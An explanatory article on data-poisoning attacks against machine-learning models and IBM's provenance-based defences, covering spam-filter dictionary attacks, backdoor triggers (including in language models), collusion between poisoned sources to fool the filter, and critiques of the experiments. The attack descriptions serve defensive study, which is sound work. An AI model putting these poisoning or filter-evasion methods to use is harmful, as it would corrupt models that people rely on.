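# Using data provenance to defend machine learning against poisoning, with Stackelberg models of attacker and defender

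## Poisoned training data and records of its origin

Data poisoning is the corruption of a machine-learning model through its training data. A training algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs fit a large body of examples, so anyone who can add or alter examples can change the model without touching its code. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that developers gather much of their data from anonymous and unverified sources on the web, where an outsider need only post corrupted material and wait for scraping software to collect it.

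Some defences use the origin of the data rather than its content. If a record shows which device or account supplied each data point, a defender can test whether one supplier's data, as a group, make the model worse, and drop them if they do. The defender must also decide how strict the filter should be, knowing that attackers will adapt to it. Some researchers use game theory to make that decision, particularly Stackelberg games, in which one side moves first and the other sees the move before responding.

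### A poisoned spam filter

SpamBayes is a spam filter that learns from messages already labelled as spam or as legitimate mail. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, showed how little it takes to ruin it. The filter gives every word a score. Leaving aside a smoothing step, the score is

score = s / (s + h),

where s is the fraction of spam messages that contain the word and h is the fraction of legitimate messages that do. A score near 1 points to spam and a score near 0 to legitimate mail. SpamBayes combines the most telling word scores into one score for the whole message. By default it passes messages up to 0.15 as legitimate, marks those above 0.9 as spam and labels the rest "unsure".

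Suppose a company trains the filter on 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate messages, and the word "invoice" occurs in 10 of the spam messages and 100 of the legitimate ones. The word's score is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.10), or about 0.09, which counts strongly in a message's favour. Without breaking into the company's systems, an attacker then sends it 100 junk messages containing the word. The company correctly labels them spam and retrains the filter. The word now occurs in 110 of 1,100 spam messages, so its score rises to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.5, and it no longer helps a genuine invoice get through.

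An attacker who knows nothing about the victim except the language of the mail can do this to all words at once. Each message in what Nelson and colleagues call a dictionary attack contains an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words. About a hundred such messages, 1% of a training set of 10,000, left the filter so inaccurate that most users would have gained nothing by keeping it. A variant built from 90,000 common words in Usenet newsgroups caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail, also at 1%. Nelson and colleagues concede that the percentage makes the attack look somewhat more efficient than it is, because the messages are enormous. At 2% of the messages, the Usenet variant contained 6.4 times as many words as the whole original dataset.

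### Availability attacks, targeted attacks and backdoors

The dictionary attack is an availability attack, meant to lower the model's accuracy on all inputs until the model is useless. A targeted attack changes the output on particular inputs and leaves the rest mostly unchanged. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants a rival's bid to go unread and sends the victim spam containing the names of the rival's company, products and employees. They tried this "focused" attack on 20 legitimate messages, adding 300 attack emails to an inbox of 5,000. When the attacker guessed just 30% of the words in each target message, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets.

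A backdoor is a targeted attack in which the attacker adds a pattern, called the trigger, to some training examples and gives them the wrong label, so that the trained model gives the wrong answer whenever the trigger appears. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that the model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger. The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces the first backdoor attack to BadNets, a 2017 project in which researchers added a small patch to training images and relabelled them. Early attacks on language models used triggers as short as the letters "cf". To use a backdoor, the attacker needs access to both the training data and, later, the inputs of the deployed model.

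For a defender, the most important difference between these attacks is how visible they are. According to NIST, availability attacks are usually noticeable because they lower ordinary performance figures, while targeted attacks are notoriously hard to defend against.

Terminology varies across the literature. Nelson and colleagues class their focused attack as a targeted availability attack because it blocks legitimate mail, whereas NIST classes targeted poisoning as an integrity violation. Fendley and colleagues complain that even "poisoning" has several meanings. Some researchers use it only for tampering with data, while others also use it for tampering with the training procedure, which is called model poisoning.

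### What a provenance record contains

*Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues at IBM, 2018) proposed using the origin of data to detect poisoned data, to the group's knowledge for the first time. In its running example, a regulator like the US Environmental Protection Agency wants to learn how factory emissions affect a city's air. The regulator installs sensors around each factory, which measure the chemical composition of the emissions and send the readings through gateways to the cloud. There the regulator combines the readings with measurements of overall air quality to train a model, which it uses to decide how much of each chemical a factory may emit.

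A factory that emits a harmful chemical would prefer that the model not learn to link the chemical with air pollution. Its managers can release the chemical beside the sensors on days when they expect the air to be very clean. The training data then show high concentrations of the chemical together with clean air, and the model fails to learn the link. The sensor works correctly throughout, so inspecting it would reveal nothing wrong. But the managers cannot make the reading appear to come from another factory's sensor.

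Baracaldo and colleagues base their terms on this asymmetry. Each data point carries a provenance record, which is metadata about where the point came from and what happened to it since. A field in the record, such as the sensor number, is a provenance feature. A value of that field, such as sensor 17, is a provenance signature (unrelated to cryptographic signatures). All the data points that share a signature form a segment, and the device, account or site that supplied them is the source. A reading from sensor 17 belongs to that sensor's segment, but also to the segment for its firmware version and the segment for the hour it was collected. The defender chooses which feature to divide the data by.

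*Detecting And Mitigating Poison Attacks Using Data Provenance*, an IBM patent application (Baracaldo-Angel, Chen and colleagues, 2020), has a longer list of possible fields, including network addresses, GPS coordinates, the person who annotated the data, the software operations applied to it, and the reputation of the source. It also extends the idea to settings with no purpose-built provenance record. A fraudster may misreport card transactions to mislead a fraud detector, but cannot choose which account a transaction appears on. Similarly, a tweet sent from a hacked Twitter account still comes from that account. Baracaldo and colleagues cite the chatbot Tay, which Microsoft withdrew after 16 hours because users had been tweeting offensive phrases for it to learn from. The Twitter account would have been the natural feature for grouping Tay's training data.

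### Testing one data point at a time

The test that IBM's method adapts is older and takes no notice of origin. Nelson and colleagues proposed it alongside their attacks and called it Reject on Negative Impact, or RONI. (NIST expands the letters as "Region of Non-Interest", which is not the original name.) The idea is to train with and without a suspect data point and see whether the point does damage. For a candidate email the steps are these:

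1. Draw 20 messages at random from the initial pool of mail as a small training set, and another 50 as a validation set.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and a second on the same 20 plus the candidate.
3. Run both filters on the validation set and count how many more mistakes the second one makes.
4. Do this five times with fresh draws and average the results. If the candidate does enough harm, leave it out of training.

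Nelson and colleagues tried the procedure on 120 ordinary spam messages and on seven variants of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each variant. Each attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. Any threshold between these two values separates the two groups without error. The experiment was small, and they describe it as preliminary.

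This test is reliable only if the validation messages are free of tampering. If an attacker's messages are among them, a filter that has learned the wrong patterns may still score well. The defender therefore needs a trusted set, which is data known to be clean and used to judge whether other data harm the model. In the air-quality case, the regulator could obtain one by physically guarding a few sensors or checking some readings by hand. Both cost money, so the trusted set will usually be small.

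RONI also needs a threshold, and the right one is not obvious in advance because adding even a clean point shifts accuracy a little by chance. Calibrated RONI uses trusted data to measure this shift. Baracaldo and colleagues, who credit the refinement to Nelson's *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010), divide the trusted set into 20 baseline points, 50 calibration points and 100 validation points, and repeat the sampling 10 times. They do not spell out every step, but the procedure appears to be as follows. The defender trains a model on the baseline points, adds the calibration points one at a time, and records how far each one moves accuracy on the validation points. Because the calibration points are known to be clean, these changes give a normal range. The defender then tests each untrusted point in the same way and rejects it if it does more harm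 than clean points do.

Calibration does not fix RONI's failure on targeted attacks. Nelson and colleagues found that the test could not tell focused attack emails from ordinary spam. RONI can detect a dictionary attack because it affects mail of every sort, including the mail in the validation set, but a focused attack affects one future message that the defender does not yet have. Any defence that measures harm by general accuracy can miss targeted attacks for the same reason, however it groups the data, unless the trusted set includes inputs of the kind under attack.

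Testing points one at a time works poorly against availability attacks because a single point has too little effect to measure. In a training set of 1,000 points it makes up 0.1% of the data, and on 100 validation points accuracy can change only in steps of one percentage point. A poisoned point that shifts the boundary between two classes without moving it past any validation point therefore appears harmless, though 200 such points may shift the boundary a long way. RONI trains on just 20 messages, so the candidate makes up almost 5% of the data when it is added, but a filter trained on so few messages is very erratic. Only about 25 of the 50 validation messages were legitimate, and adding spam that was not part of an attack could still make the filter misclassify 4.4 more of them. Dictionary emails stood out despite this variation because each contained tens of thousands of words, and there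 is no reason to expect subtler poison to do the same. Baracaldo-Angel and colleagues argue that testing a whole segment at once amplifies the effect of the poison in it, which makes up for a test set that is small or covers the possible inputs badly.

The test is also slow, because each candidate needs at least one retraining of its own. Testing 10,000 untrusted points with 10 repetitions each means training 100,000 models before the real training begins. If the same points come from 10 sensors, there are only 10 segments to test. Baracaldo and colleagues note that testing by point generally takes on the order of m times as many models as testing by segment, where m is the average number of points in a segment. The difference may be tolerable for a simple spam filter, but it rules out testing by point for a model that takes hours to train.

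### What provenance defences assume

Baracaldo and colleagues assume a strong attacker, who may have data similar to the training set, use them to design the poison, and change both the measurements and the labels of the points they control. The attacker may aim to wreck the model or only to hide the effect of one chemical. The defence relies on other limits on what the attacker can do.

IBM's group assumes that the attacker cannot forge the record, and relies on other technology to ensure this, such as sensors whose hardware signs each reading and storage that nobody can rewrite. This technology protects only the statement of origin. A reading from sensor 17 can be completely wrong about the city's air, but the record will still correctly identify the sensor, which is all a defender needs to know to remove its data.

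Another assumption is that the attacker controls only some of the sources. This is reasonable for physical sensors, since a factory manager can reach the sensors at one factory but would find it very expensive to reach them all. Baracaldo-Angel and colleagues make the same assumption about Twitter and card accounts, where it seems less reasonable. Goldblum and colleagues describe attacks on recommendation systems that work by creating fake users. If new accounts are free, an attacker can spread the poisoned data over as many as they like, so that each contributes too little to notice.

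Finally, the defender's chosen feature must group the poisoned data together. Dividing the air-quality data by sensor or factory does this, because the tampering happens at particular sites. Dividing it by hour of collection could mix one factory's false readings with everyone else's honest ones. But if the attacker got in through a flaw in one firmware version, firmware version would be the right feature, and dividing by sensor would scatter the poisoned data across many small segments. The defender has to guess the attacker's route beforehand, and signing hardware doesn't help with that. This is probably the hardest assumption to satisfy. A wrong guess also loses honest data, because the defender removes whole segments.

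### Terms from game theory

An attacker who knows how the filter works will design the poison around it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph et al., 2011) therefore describes learning under attack as a game in which the defender picks a learning algorithm and the attacker, who may know which one, then picks a way of corrupting the data. In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a strategy first, and the follower observes it and then chooses. A player's best response is the choice that serves that player best given what the other does. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower plays a best response to the leader's strategy, and the leader has picked the strategy that turns out best once that response is taken into account. A Nash equilibrium, which has no order of moves, is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. Either player may also use a mixed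 strategy, choosing at random with fixed probabilities. If the leader does this, the follower knows the probabilities but not the result of the draw.

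## IBM's filter with a trusted test set

In 2017, a year before they published the air-quality example, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, applied RONI's with-and-without test to whole segments of data. Their Algorithm 1 is for a defender who has a trusted set. The defender also needs provenance records for the untrusted data, a provenance feature to divide them by, and a learning algorithm, which can be any that learns from labelled examples. The steps are these:

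1. Set the trusted points aside as a test set, and treat everything else as untrusted training data.
2. Divide the untrusted data into segments by the chosen feature.
3. Take the first segment. Train one model on all the untrusted data and another on all of it except this segment.
4. Measure the accuracy of both models on the trusted set.
5. If the model trained without the segment is more accurate, flag the segment and delete it from the training data. Otherwise keep it.
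6. Go on to the next segment, using whatever training data remain.

After the last segment, the defender trains the final model on the data that are left.

RONI tests a candidate by adding it to a small set of messages. Algorithm 1 instead removes a segment from the whole untrusted pool, so poison from other sources may still affect both models it compares. The order of testing also matters because each deletion takes effect immediately. Later segments are tested with a cleaner model, but a segment that passed early is never retested.

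For k segments, k + 1 trainings are enough (Baracaldo and colleagues count k retrainings), although the algorithm as written trains two models per segment. The full model changes only after a deletion, and it is then the same as the filtered model just trained. In the 2018 version of their main experiment, 12 devices supplied 1,200 points, so the filter would need 13 trainings. RONI would need at least 1,200, or 12,000 with the ten repetitions per point that they used for the calibrated version.

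### Setting the threshold

The 2017 rule deletes a segment if accuracy rises at all without it, so the chance movements that calibrated RONI allows for are bound to cost the defender some honest sources. In their 2018 paper Baracaldo and colleagues added a calibration procedure to measure how large these chance movements are. In each trial the defender does the following:

1. Delete one segment's worth of points, picked at random, from the untrusted data, and draw the same number of points at random from the trusted set.
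2. Train one model on the remaining untrusted data and another on the same data plus the trusted points from step 1.
3. Compare the two models on the rest of the trusted set and record the difference in accuracy.

As in calibrated RONI, the recorded differences give the normal range, here for a whole honest segment. In the patent application, Baracaldo-Angel and colleagues define ω as the accuracy of the model trained without a segment minus the accuracy of the model trained with it. The defender deletes the segment if ω is greater than a threshold ε. In the 2018 experiments, ε was the mean of the differences from 20 calibration trials plus one standard deviation.

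As an example with invented numbers, suppose the defender runs five trials in which leaving out the clean points changes accuracy by −1.5, −1.5, −0.5, +0.5 and +0.5 percentage points. The mean is −0.5 and the sample standard deviation is 1.0, so the threshold is −0.5 + 1.0 = +0.5 points. The model trained on every sensor's data scores 81.0%. Without sensor 4 it scores 81.3%, a gain of 0.3 points, so the defender keeps that sensor's data. Without sensor 17 it scores 84.0%, a gain of 3.0 points, so the defender deletes that sensor's data. Under the 2017 rule, the defender would have deleted both sensors' data and rejected two of the five clean samples.

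A threshold of one standard deviation is fairly aggressive. If the differences follow a normal distribution, about 16% of clean segments exceed it by chance, so a defender with ten honest devices can expect to lose one or two of them. That loss may be acceptable where honest sources duplicate one another. Baracaldo and colleagues note that the defender can raise the threshold to discard less clean data, but would then miss more poison. The defender can also derive the threshold from a significance test. They do not consider an attacker who knows the threshold and aims just below it, which game theory can model.

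The 2018 paper also covers systems with many sources. If 1,000 sensors contribute equally, removing one has no measurable effect, and RONI has the same problem with individual data points. The paper proposes picking 10 to 20 segments at random, training one model on them alone and another on them plus the segment under test, and comparing the two. The tested segment then makes up between 5% and 9% of the larger training set. The defender repeats this several times with new random segments and applies the threshold to the average difference. The tests are independent, so all the models can train in parallel.

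### The experiment on synthetic data

Baracaldo and colleagues at IBM tested the filter on support vector machines, which separate two classes of data with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. The main experiment used an artificial dataset with two features and two classes, and an attack that Yan Zhou and colleagues published in 2012. The attacker takes a legitimate point, flips its label and moves it part of the way towards the class under attack. The IBM group set the attack's strength to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and placed the two classes close together, which makes the poison hardest to detect.

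Ten honest devices supplied 1,000 legitimate points and two dishonest devices supplied 200 poisoned ones. The researchers trained four models and compared them on 5,000 separate clean points. The first model learned from the legitimate data only, which is what a perfect filter would leave. The second learned from all the data, with no defence. The third learned from the data left by IBM's filter, and the fourth from the data left by calibrated RONI. Both defences had trusted sets of the same size. All results are averages over 20 runs.

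Without a defence, the attack lowered accuracy by about 20%. In the 2017 experiment, IBM's filter needed at least 120 trusted points to do better than no defence, and it levelled off close to perfect detection at 280. For the calibrated filter of 2018, these numbers were 100 and 380. Calibrated RONI performed poorly in 2017 even with large trusted sets, and in 2018 it did worse than IBM's filter at nearly every trusted set size.

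Baracaldo and colleagues do not explain why the later version needed more trusted data to level off. One possible reason is that calibration uses trusted data. Each device supplied 100 points, so every trial takes 100 trusted points for training. A trusted set of 380 points then leaves only 280 to measure with, and a set of 100 leaves none. The main text of the 2018 paper does not explain how calibration worked with sets that small.

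### When the attacker controls more devices

In 2017, Baracaldo and colleagues then kept the number of devices fixed and raised the share under the attacker's control from 10% to 70%, repeating this for several segment sizes. The table gives some of their results, as percentages of test points classified correctly. With two classes, 50% is no better than chance.

| Points per device | Devices compromised | No defence | Calibrated RONI | IBM's filter | Perfect detection |
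|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 68.44 | 73.47 | 80.18 | 87.32 |
| 10 | 20% | 50.14 | 50.58 | 75.36 | 90.47 |
| 10 | 50% | 50.00 | 50.00 | 67.01 | 84.61 |
| 10 | 70% | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 76.90 |
| 50 | 10% | 85.79 | 89.04 | 83.43 | 93.06 |
| 50 | 20% | 62.09 | 65.91 | 72.84 | 92.98 |
| 50 | 50% | 50.00 | 50.00 | 83.25 | 92.47 |
| 50 | 70% | 50.00 | 50.00 | 56.29 | 91.36 |
| 70 | 10% | 87.82 | 90.09 | 87.99 | 92.87 |
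| 70 | 20% | 67.56 | 72.76 | 79.18 | 92.97 |
| 70 | 50% | 50.00 | 50.00 | 71.97 | 92.63 |
| 70 | 70% | 50.00 | 50.00 | 59.77 | 92.56 |

The filter did worst when the attack was weakest. With 50 data points per device and 10% of devices compromised, it left the model 2.4 percentage points less accurate than no defence and 5.6 percentage points less accurate than RONI. With 70 data points per device, it was almost no better than no defence, and RONI again did better. The likely cause is that the filter has no threshold. When only one device in ten is compromised, the filter can delete any of the nine honest ones by mistake, and the poison does so little harm that these mistakes can reduce accuracy more than the attack does. This matters because a defender will usually face few compromised sources, or none. None of these experiments tested the filter without an attack.

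When the attacker controlled 20% or more of the devices, IBM's filter did far better than RONI, which had stopped helping by 30%. But it still fell well short of perfect detection, often by 20 percentage points. Oddly, with 50 data points per device, the filter averaged 83.25% when half the devices were compromised but only 72.84% when a fifth were. Results probably varied a lot from run to run, and the table gives no measure of the spread.

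In the 2017 paper's table, the filter raised accuracy by 17 to 33 percentage points when the attacker controlled exactly half the devices. Baracaldo and colleagues also state that neither method improves accuracy once the attacker controls half the devices or more, but that statement describes a separate set of runs in which each device supplied 100 data points. Segment size is the only difference they report between those runs and the ones in the table.

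In 2018, Baracaldo and colleagues returned to the case of 100 points per device, with ten devices and 300 trusted points, and reported gains with up to 70% of the devices compromised. Segment size cannot explain the change from 2017, because it was the same. The calibrated threshold was new, and the trusted set may have been larger, but they do not give its size for the 2017 runs.

Calibration could plausibly make this difference, though Baracaldo and colleagues do not explain how. They attribute the 2017 failure to both of the compared models having learned from mostly poisoned data. If both score about 50%, removing one more poisoned segment changes nothing, and the 2017 rule keeps a segment when the scores tie. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that adding clean data to such a training set raises accuracy by 6 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 4. The calibration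 mean is then −6 and the threshold is −6 + 4 = −2. A poisoned segment whose removal changes nothing has an ω of 0, which is above −2, so the defender deletes it. An honest segment whose removal lowers accuracy by 6 percentage points has an ω of −6, so it stays. In heavily poisoned data, the calibrated filter therefore removes sources that help less than clean data would, even if deleting them one at a time brings no visible gain.

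### The experiment on handwritten digits

In the other experiment, the classifier had to distinguish 4 from 0 in images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The poisoned points came from a more elaborate attack, described in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012). The attacker calculates how a malicious point will change the classifier's boundary, then repeatedly shifts the point in the direction that most increases the classifier's errors. The original method adjusts a single point, so IBM's group modified it to produce several.

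Again there were ten honest devices and two dishonest ones, but only 120 training points, 20 of them poisoned. The results are averages of just five runs. With 90 trusted points, IBM's filter greatly improved the final model, while RONI needed at least 120 trusted points to do better than no defence. By 150, IBM's filter had levelled off at nearly the accuracy of perfect detection, and it stayed ahead of RONI at every size of trusted set.

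Those trusted sets are very large for the task. The honest devices contributed 100 images in total, so a defender with 120 or 150 verified images had more clean data than those devices had supplied. Such a defender could train on the verified images alone.

The same doubt applies to the synthetic data. In the 2017 table, a model trained only on honest data reached 91.36% when devices supplied 50 points each and 70% were compromised. If there were ten devices, as in 2018, that model learned from 150 points. A defender with the 280 trusted points at which the filter levelled off could probably have trained on those alone and matched a perfect filter. Neither paper by Baracaldo and colleagues includes this comparison, which is needed to show whether the filter was worth running.

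They suggested something similar for future work. The defender would split the trusted data into a training set and a test set, train a model on the training set, and check whether adding each untrusted source makes the model worse. They suspected that this would work better than Algorithm 1 when most of the untrusted data are poisoned and there are enough trusted data. Algorithm 1 makes more sense when the trusted data are too few to train on or come from too few places. For example, a regulator who guards three sensors has clean readings from three sites but wants a model of the whole city. But the trusted readings may then also be a poor test of data from other sites.

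### Running time

Baracaldo-Angel and colleagues timed both methods on 500 to 9,500 training points, with the number of devices fixed, to measure how much time testing by segment saves. They found IBM's filter faster throughout, but only by a factor of about two to three.

That is much less than you would expect from the number of models, probably because the models differ in size. RONI as they ran it starts from a baseline of 20 points, so each of its many models trains very quickly, while IBM's filter trains each of its few models on nearly the whole dataset. Calibration adds more computation, since 20 trials require 40 more models, about three times the 13 needed to test 12 devices. For a large neural network, even one retraining per source might take too much computation.

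### Choosing the feature and the segment size

Algorithm 1 does not check the defender's choice of provenance feature. Baracaldo-Angel and colleagues regard the choice as a way to use what the defender already knows about weak points in data collection, such as a vulnerable location or a suspicious timing pattern. IBM's experiments do not test how well people make this choice, because the researchers divided the data by device and put all the poison on particular devices, which guaranteed that device was the right feature.

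Larger segments are easier to test, but deleting one by mistake loses more legitimate data. Baracaldo and colleagues conclude from their 2017 table that the filter's advantage over RONI tends to shrink as devices contribute more points. This is true when 10% or 20% of devices are compromised, but from 50% upwards the advantage is mostly larger with 50 or 70 points per device than with 10.

They suggest dividing the data by several features at once, such as device and firmware version. These smaller segments would limit the damage from a wrong deletion, and would separate genuine readings from false ones if an attacker got into a device only after a particular update. But the defender would have more segments to test, and each would have a weaker effect.

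### How realistic the tests were

Baracaldo and colleagues tested the filter under easier conditions than a real attacker would create. In the 2017 experiments, compromised devices sent only poisoned data and honest devices sent only legitimate data, a simplification the researchers acknowledge. A factory manager who tampers with a sensor on a few clear days leaves most of its readings genuine. Those genuine readings offset some of the harm, so the segment may pass the test. If it fails, the regulator loses the genuine readings too. The honest devices in the experiments also drew on the same pool of data, whereas real sensors differ. An honest sensor beside an unusual factory could look harmful just because the trusted set contains nothing like its data.

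The attackers also did not respond to the defence. Both attacks date from 2012, before the filter existed, and their designers aimed them at an undefended classifier and did not try to keep each device's poison below a threshold. The experiments therefore give a fair idea of how the filter handles an attacker who doesn't know about it, but show little about how it would handle the well-informed attacker that IBM's group describes in its own assumptions.

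The last restriction is that the attacker in every experiment wanted to lower overall accuracy, which was also what the filter measured. IBM's overview of the project recommends the provenance filter for poison meant to reduce a model's performance. For backdoors it recommends another IBM method, activation clustering, which looks for poisoned examples by grouping the internal signals that training examples produce in a neural network. Algorithm 1 shares RONI's weakness against targeted attacks, since many poisoning attacks leave a model's validation performance unchanged, as *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) notes. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) finds most training-time defences largely ineffective against stealthy backdoors and against "clean-label" attacks, in which the attacker alters examples but leaves their labels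 correct.

### Later versions and the price of trusted data

The method is now available for general use in an open-source library, Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Its *art.defences.detector.poison* module includes a provenance defence with and without trusted data, alongside a version of RONI. The provenance defence uses a fixed threshold, which is 0.2 unless the user changes it, whereas the library's version of RONI calibrates itself by default. If the threshold is a difference in accuracy, as the documentation suggests, the filter flags a source only when removing it improves the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. In IBM's main experiment, the whole attack, spread over two devices, lowered accuracy by only about that much, so a user who keeps the default could miss an attack of the kind the filter was built to catch.

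Baracaldo-Angel and colleagues obtained a US patent for IBM in December 2023. Before then, Sultana, Booth and colleagues (2021) had applied for a patent on a related design in *Utilizing Data Provenance to Defend Against Data Poisoning Attacks*. Their design filters training data by features derived from provenance and adds an audit step to trace the malicious source afterwards.

More recent work examines trusted sets, which the defender has to pay for. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, review defences that compare training data with examples verified as clean, and find that these defences assume between 100 and 10,000 verified images. They also cite research in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned images whose labels were correct. In the same research, the performance of five such defences collapsed when less than 1% of the supposedly clean set was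 poisoned.

IBM's filter would probably degrade more gradually. One bad point in a trusted set of 100 changes the measured accuracy by at most one percentage point. But the filter's threshold may be only about that large. IBM's experiments also assumed a perfectly clean trusted set, so they don't show how much contamination the filter tolerates.

Han and colleagues propose keeping the poisoned examples that inspectors find and flagging training data that are more similar to these than to the clean examples. In tests on small colour photographs, against three targeted attacks that use no trigger, their method found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images and discarded less than 2% of the training data. The method does not use provenance. A defender with provenance records could learn more from the same inspections by tracing each confirmed poisoned example to a source to investigate.

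Reporting standards have become stricter as well. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), a paper on automated answers to questions about building rules, recommends that every evaluation of a defence report how much accuracy the defence loses on clean data. The missing experiment for IBM's filter is to run the calibrated version on ten honest devices with no attacker and count how many of them it deletes.

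## IBM's filter without a trusted test set

A defender who cannot afford to verify any data, or who retrains too often to have time for it, has no trusted set on which to compare models. Baracaldo and colleagues designed Algorithm 2 for this case in 2017. It uses the same with-and-without comparison as Algorithm 1 but measures accuracy on part of the untrusted data. The steps are these:

1. Divide the data into segments by the chosen provenance feature.
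2. Split each segment at random, putting half of its points in a training set and half in an evaluation set.
3. Take the first segment. Train one model on the whole training set and another on the training set without this segment.
4. Leave this segment's points out of the evaluation set too, and measure the accuracy of both models on the rest.
5. If the model trained without the segment is more accurate, delete the segment from both sets. Otherwise keep it.
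6. Go on to the next segment, using whatever data remain.

In the patent application, Baracaldo-Angel and colleagues add a last step, where the defender merges what is left of the two sets and trains the final model on all of it. They also let the defender set a threshold for step 5, as in Algorithm 1. But calibration uses trusted data, so the defender has to choose the threshold another way. They suggest tuning it on a separate batch of data, which would also be untrusted in this setting.

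Line 15 of the 2017 pseudocode should delete the flagged segment from the evaluation set, as the text describes, but it deletes everything except that segment. After the first deletion, the only evaluation data left are from the flagged source, and a second deletion would leave none. The patent application repeats the error in its pseudocode, and one of its claims, read literally, has the defender test each source only on that source's data. These are almost certainly slips, because the prose descriptions are consistent. But a programmer who copied the pseudocode would compare models on data that are probably poisoned.

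### Why the evaluation data need provenance records

Suppose a factory manager has released a chemical beside sensor 17 on clean days. About half of the misleading readings go into the evaluation set. A model that has learned the false link predicts those readings better than a model trained without sensor 17, so deleting the sensor's data can look like a mistake. The defender has to remove sensor 17's readings from the evaluation set too, which requires a record of which sensor produced each reading.

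Baracaldo and colleagues illustrate this with logistic regression, which fits a smooth curve for the probability of each class. They generated 200 honest points, each with one measurement x and a label y of 0 or 1, where

P(y = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Both labels are equally likely at x = 0, so the best classifier predicts 0 below that point and 1 above it. One poisoned source then adds 10 points at x = 10 and 20 points at x = 1, all labeled 0. Half of the data go into training and half into evaluation. The table gives the results.

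| Poison in the training set | Poison in the evaluation set | Decision boundary | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 2.84 | 82% |
| No | Yes | −0.20 | 78% |
| No | No | −0.20 | 93% |

Removing the poison from training moves the boundary from 2.84 to −0.20, almost back to zero, but measured accuracy falls by four percentage points because the evaluation set still contains about ten poisoned points at x = 1. The original model labels these points 0, which matches their false labels, while the retrained model labels them 1, which counts as an error. These errors outnumber the honest points that the retrained model newly gets right. Once the defender also removes the source's points from the evaluation set, the retrained model scores higher than the original.

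The 82% appears to include the poisoned evaluation points, so comparing it with 93% is not quite what Algorithm 2 does. If the random split divided each group evenly, the poisoned model would score about 84% on the honest points alone, and the source would still fail the test by a wide margin.

The description of the simulation also appears to contain two slips, neither of which affects the argument. Baracaldo and colleagues give the total as 240 points, but 200, 10 and 20 add up to 230. They also state that x has a variance of 10, but then even the true boundary would classify only about 84% of honest points correctly on average, because so many points would lie near zero, where the labels are close to random. A standard deviation of 10 would give about 94%, much closer to the reported 93%.

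The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox also includes this version of the filter, and by default appears to set aside a fifth of the data for evaluation instead of half. Its default threshold appears to be an accuracy gain of 20 percentage points, so it would miss the poisoned source above, whose removal raises accuracy by only about 10 points.

Step 4 also increases the risk of misclassifying honest sensors in unusual places as poisoned, which Algorithm 1 can already do. If sensor 9 is the only one near a smelter, step 4 removes the evaluation data on which its readings would help. With Algorithm 1, the defender can at least put readings from such sites in the trusted set.

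### Two sources working together

Step 4 prevents an attacker from using a source's data to influence the test of that source, but the attacker can still influence the test with data from another source. In 2017, Baracaldo and colleagues assumed that sources were independent and left collusion for future work. In 2018, they studied an attacker who controls two sources, A and B. They call these attacks "targeted", although the attacks target the filter rather than the model's output on particular inputs.

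In a false-negative attack, the attacker uses B to hide A. The simulation again starts with 200 honest points. A supplies 40 points at x = 5 and B supplies 40 at x = 2.5, all labeled 0. (The paper again gives the total as 240, though these add up to 280.) The model trained on half of the data has its boundary at 4.54.

When the defender tests A, A's points leave both sets but B's points stay. The full model's predictions match the labels on B's points, because 2.5 is below the boundary at 4.54, and its accuracy is 89%. Without A's data, the boundary moves back towards zero, past B's points, so the predictions no longer match their labels. Accuracy falls to 78%, so the defender keeps A's data. B's points are about 20 of the 120 in the evaluation set, so these mismatches lower accuracy by about 17 percentage points, while the better boundary raises it by only about six on the honest points.

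The second model gets B's points wrong even after training on half of them. This happens because logistic regression fits one smooth curve to all the points rather than minimizing the number of errors, and B's points are too few to shift the curve past them.

In a false-positive attack, the attacker uses B to make an honest source look poisoned. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that poison has already moved the boundary to 4.5, and B supplies points at 4.7 with the label 0, which the model gets wrong. The defender then tests an honest sensor by retraining without its data. That data was counteracting the poison, so the boundary moves further out, to 4.9, and the model's output for B's points now matches their labels. Measured accuracy rises, so the defender deletes the honest sensor. Poison then makes up a larger share of the data, which makes the remaining tests less reliable.

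An attacker on IBM's filter would produce both effects on purpose, but statisticians know them from work on outliers, where they arise without an attacker. *Outliagnostics* (2019), a paper on visualising outliers, says that masking occurs when a point stands out as an outlier only after the analyst deletes another outlier, and swamping occurs when a normal point looks like an outlier only because another outlier is present. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) traces the discussion of masking to Frank Hampel's work in 1974.

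### Rechecking sources after each deletion

Baracaldo and colleagues propose a simple repair: whenever the defender deletes a source, the defender retests all the others, including those deleted earlier. A source that passed before may now fail because the points that hid it are gone, and a deleted source may now pass and return to the training data.

The repair works only if the defender catches B. Baracaldo and colleagues argue that the defender should, because B's points have to lie towards the shifted boundary and therefore look like ordinary poison. They report that the filter does detect B in their logistic-regression example. In the false-negative attack, this happens because A's points at x = 5 are already on the wrong side of the boundary, so they don't protect B when the defender tests it. Once B is removed, the evaluation set for a second test of A contains no misleading points.

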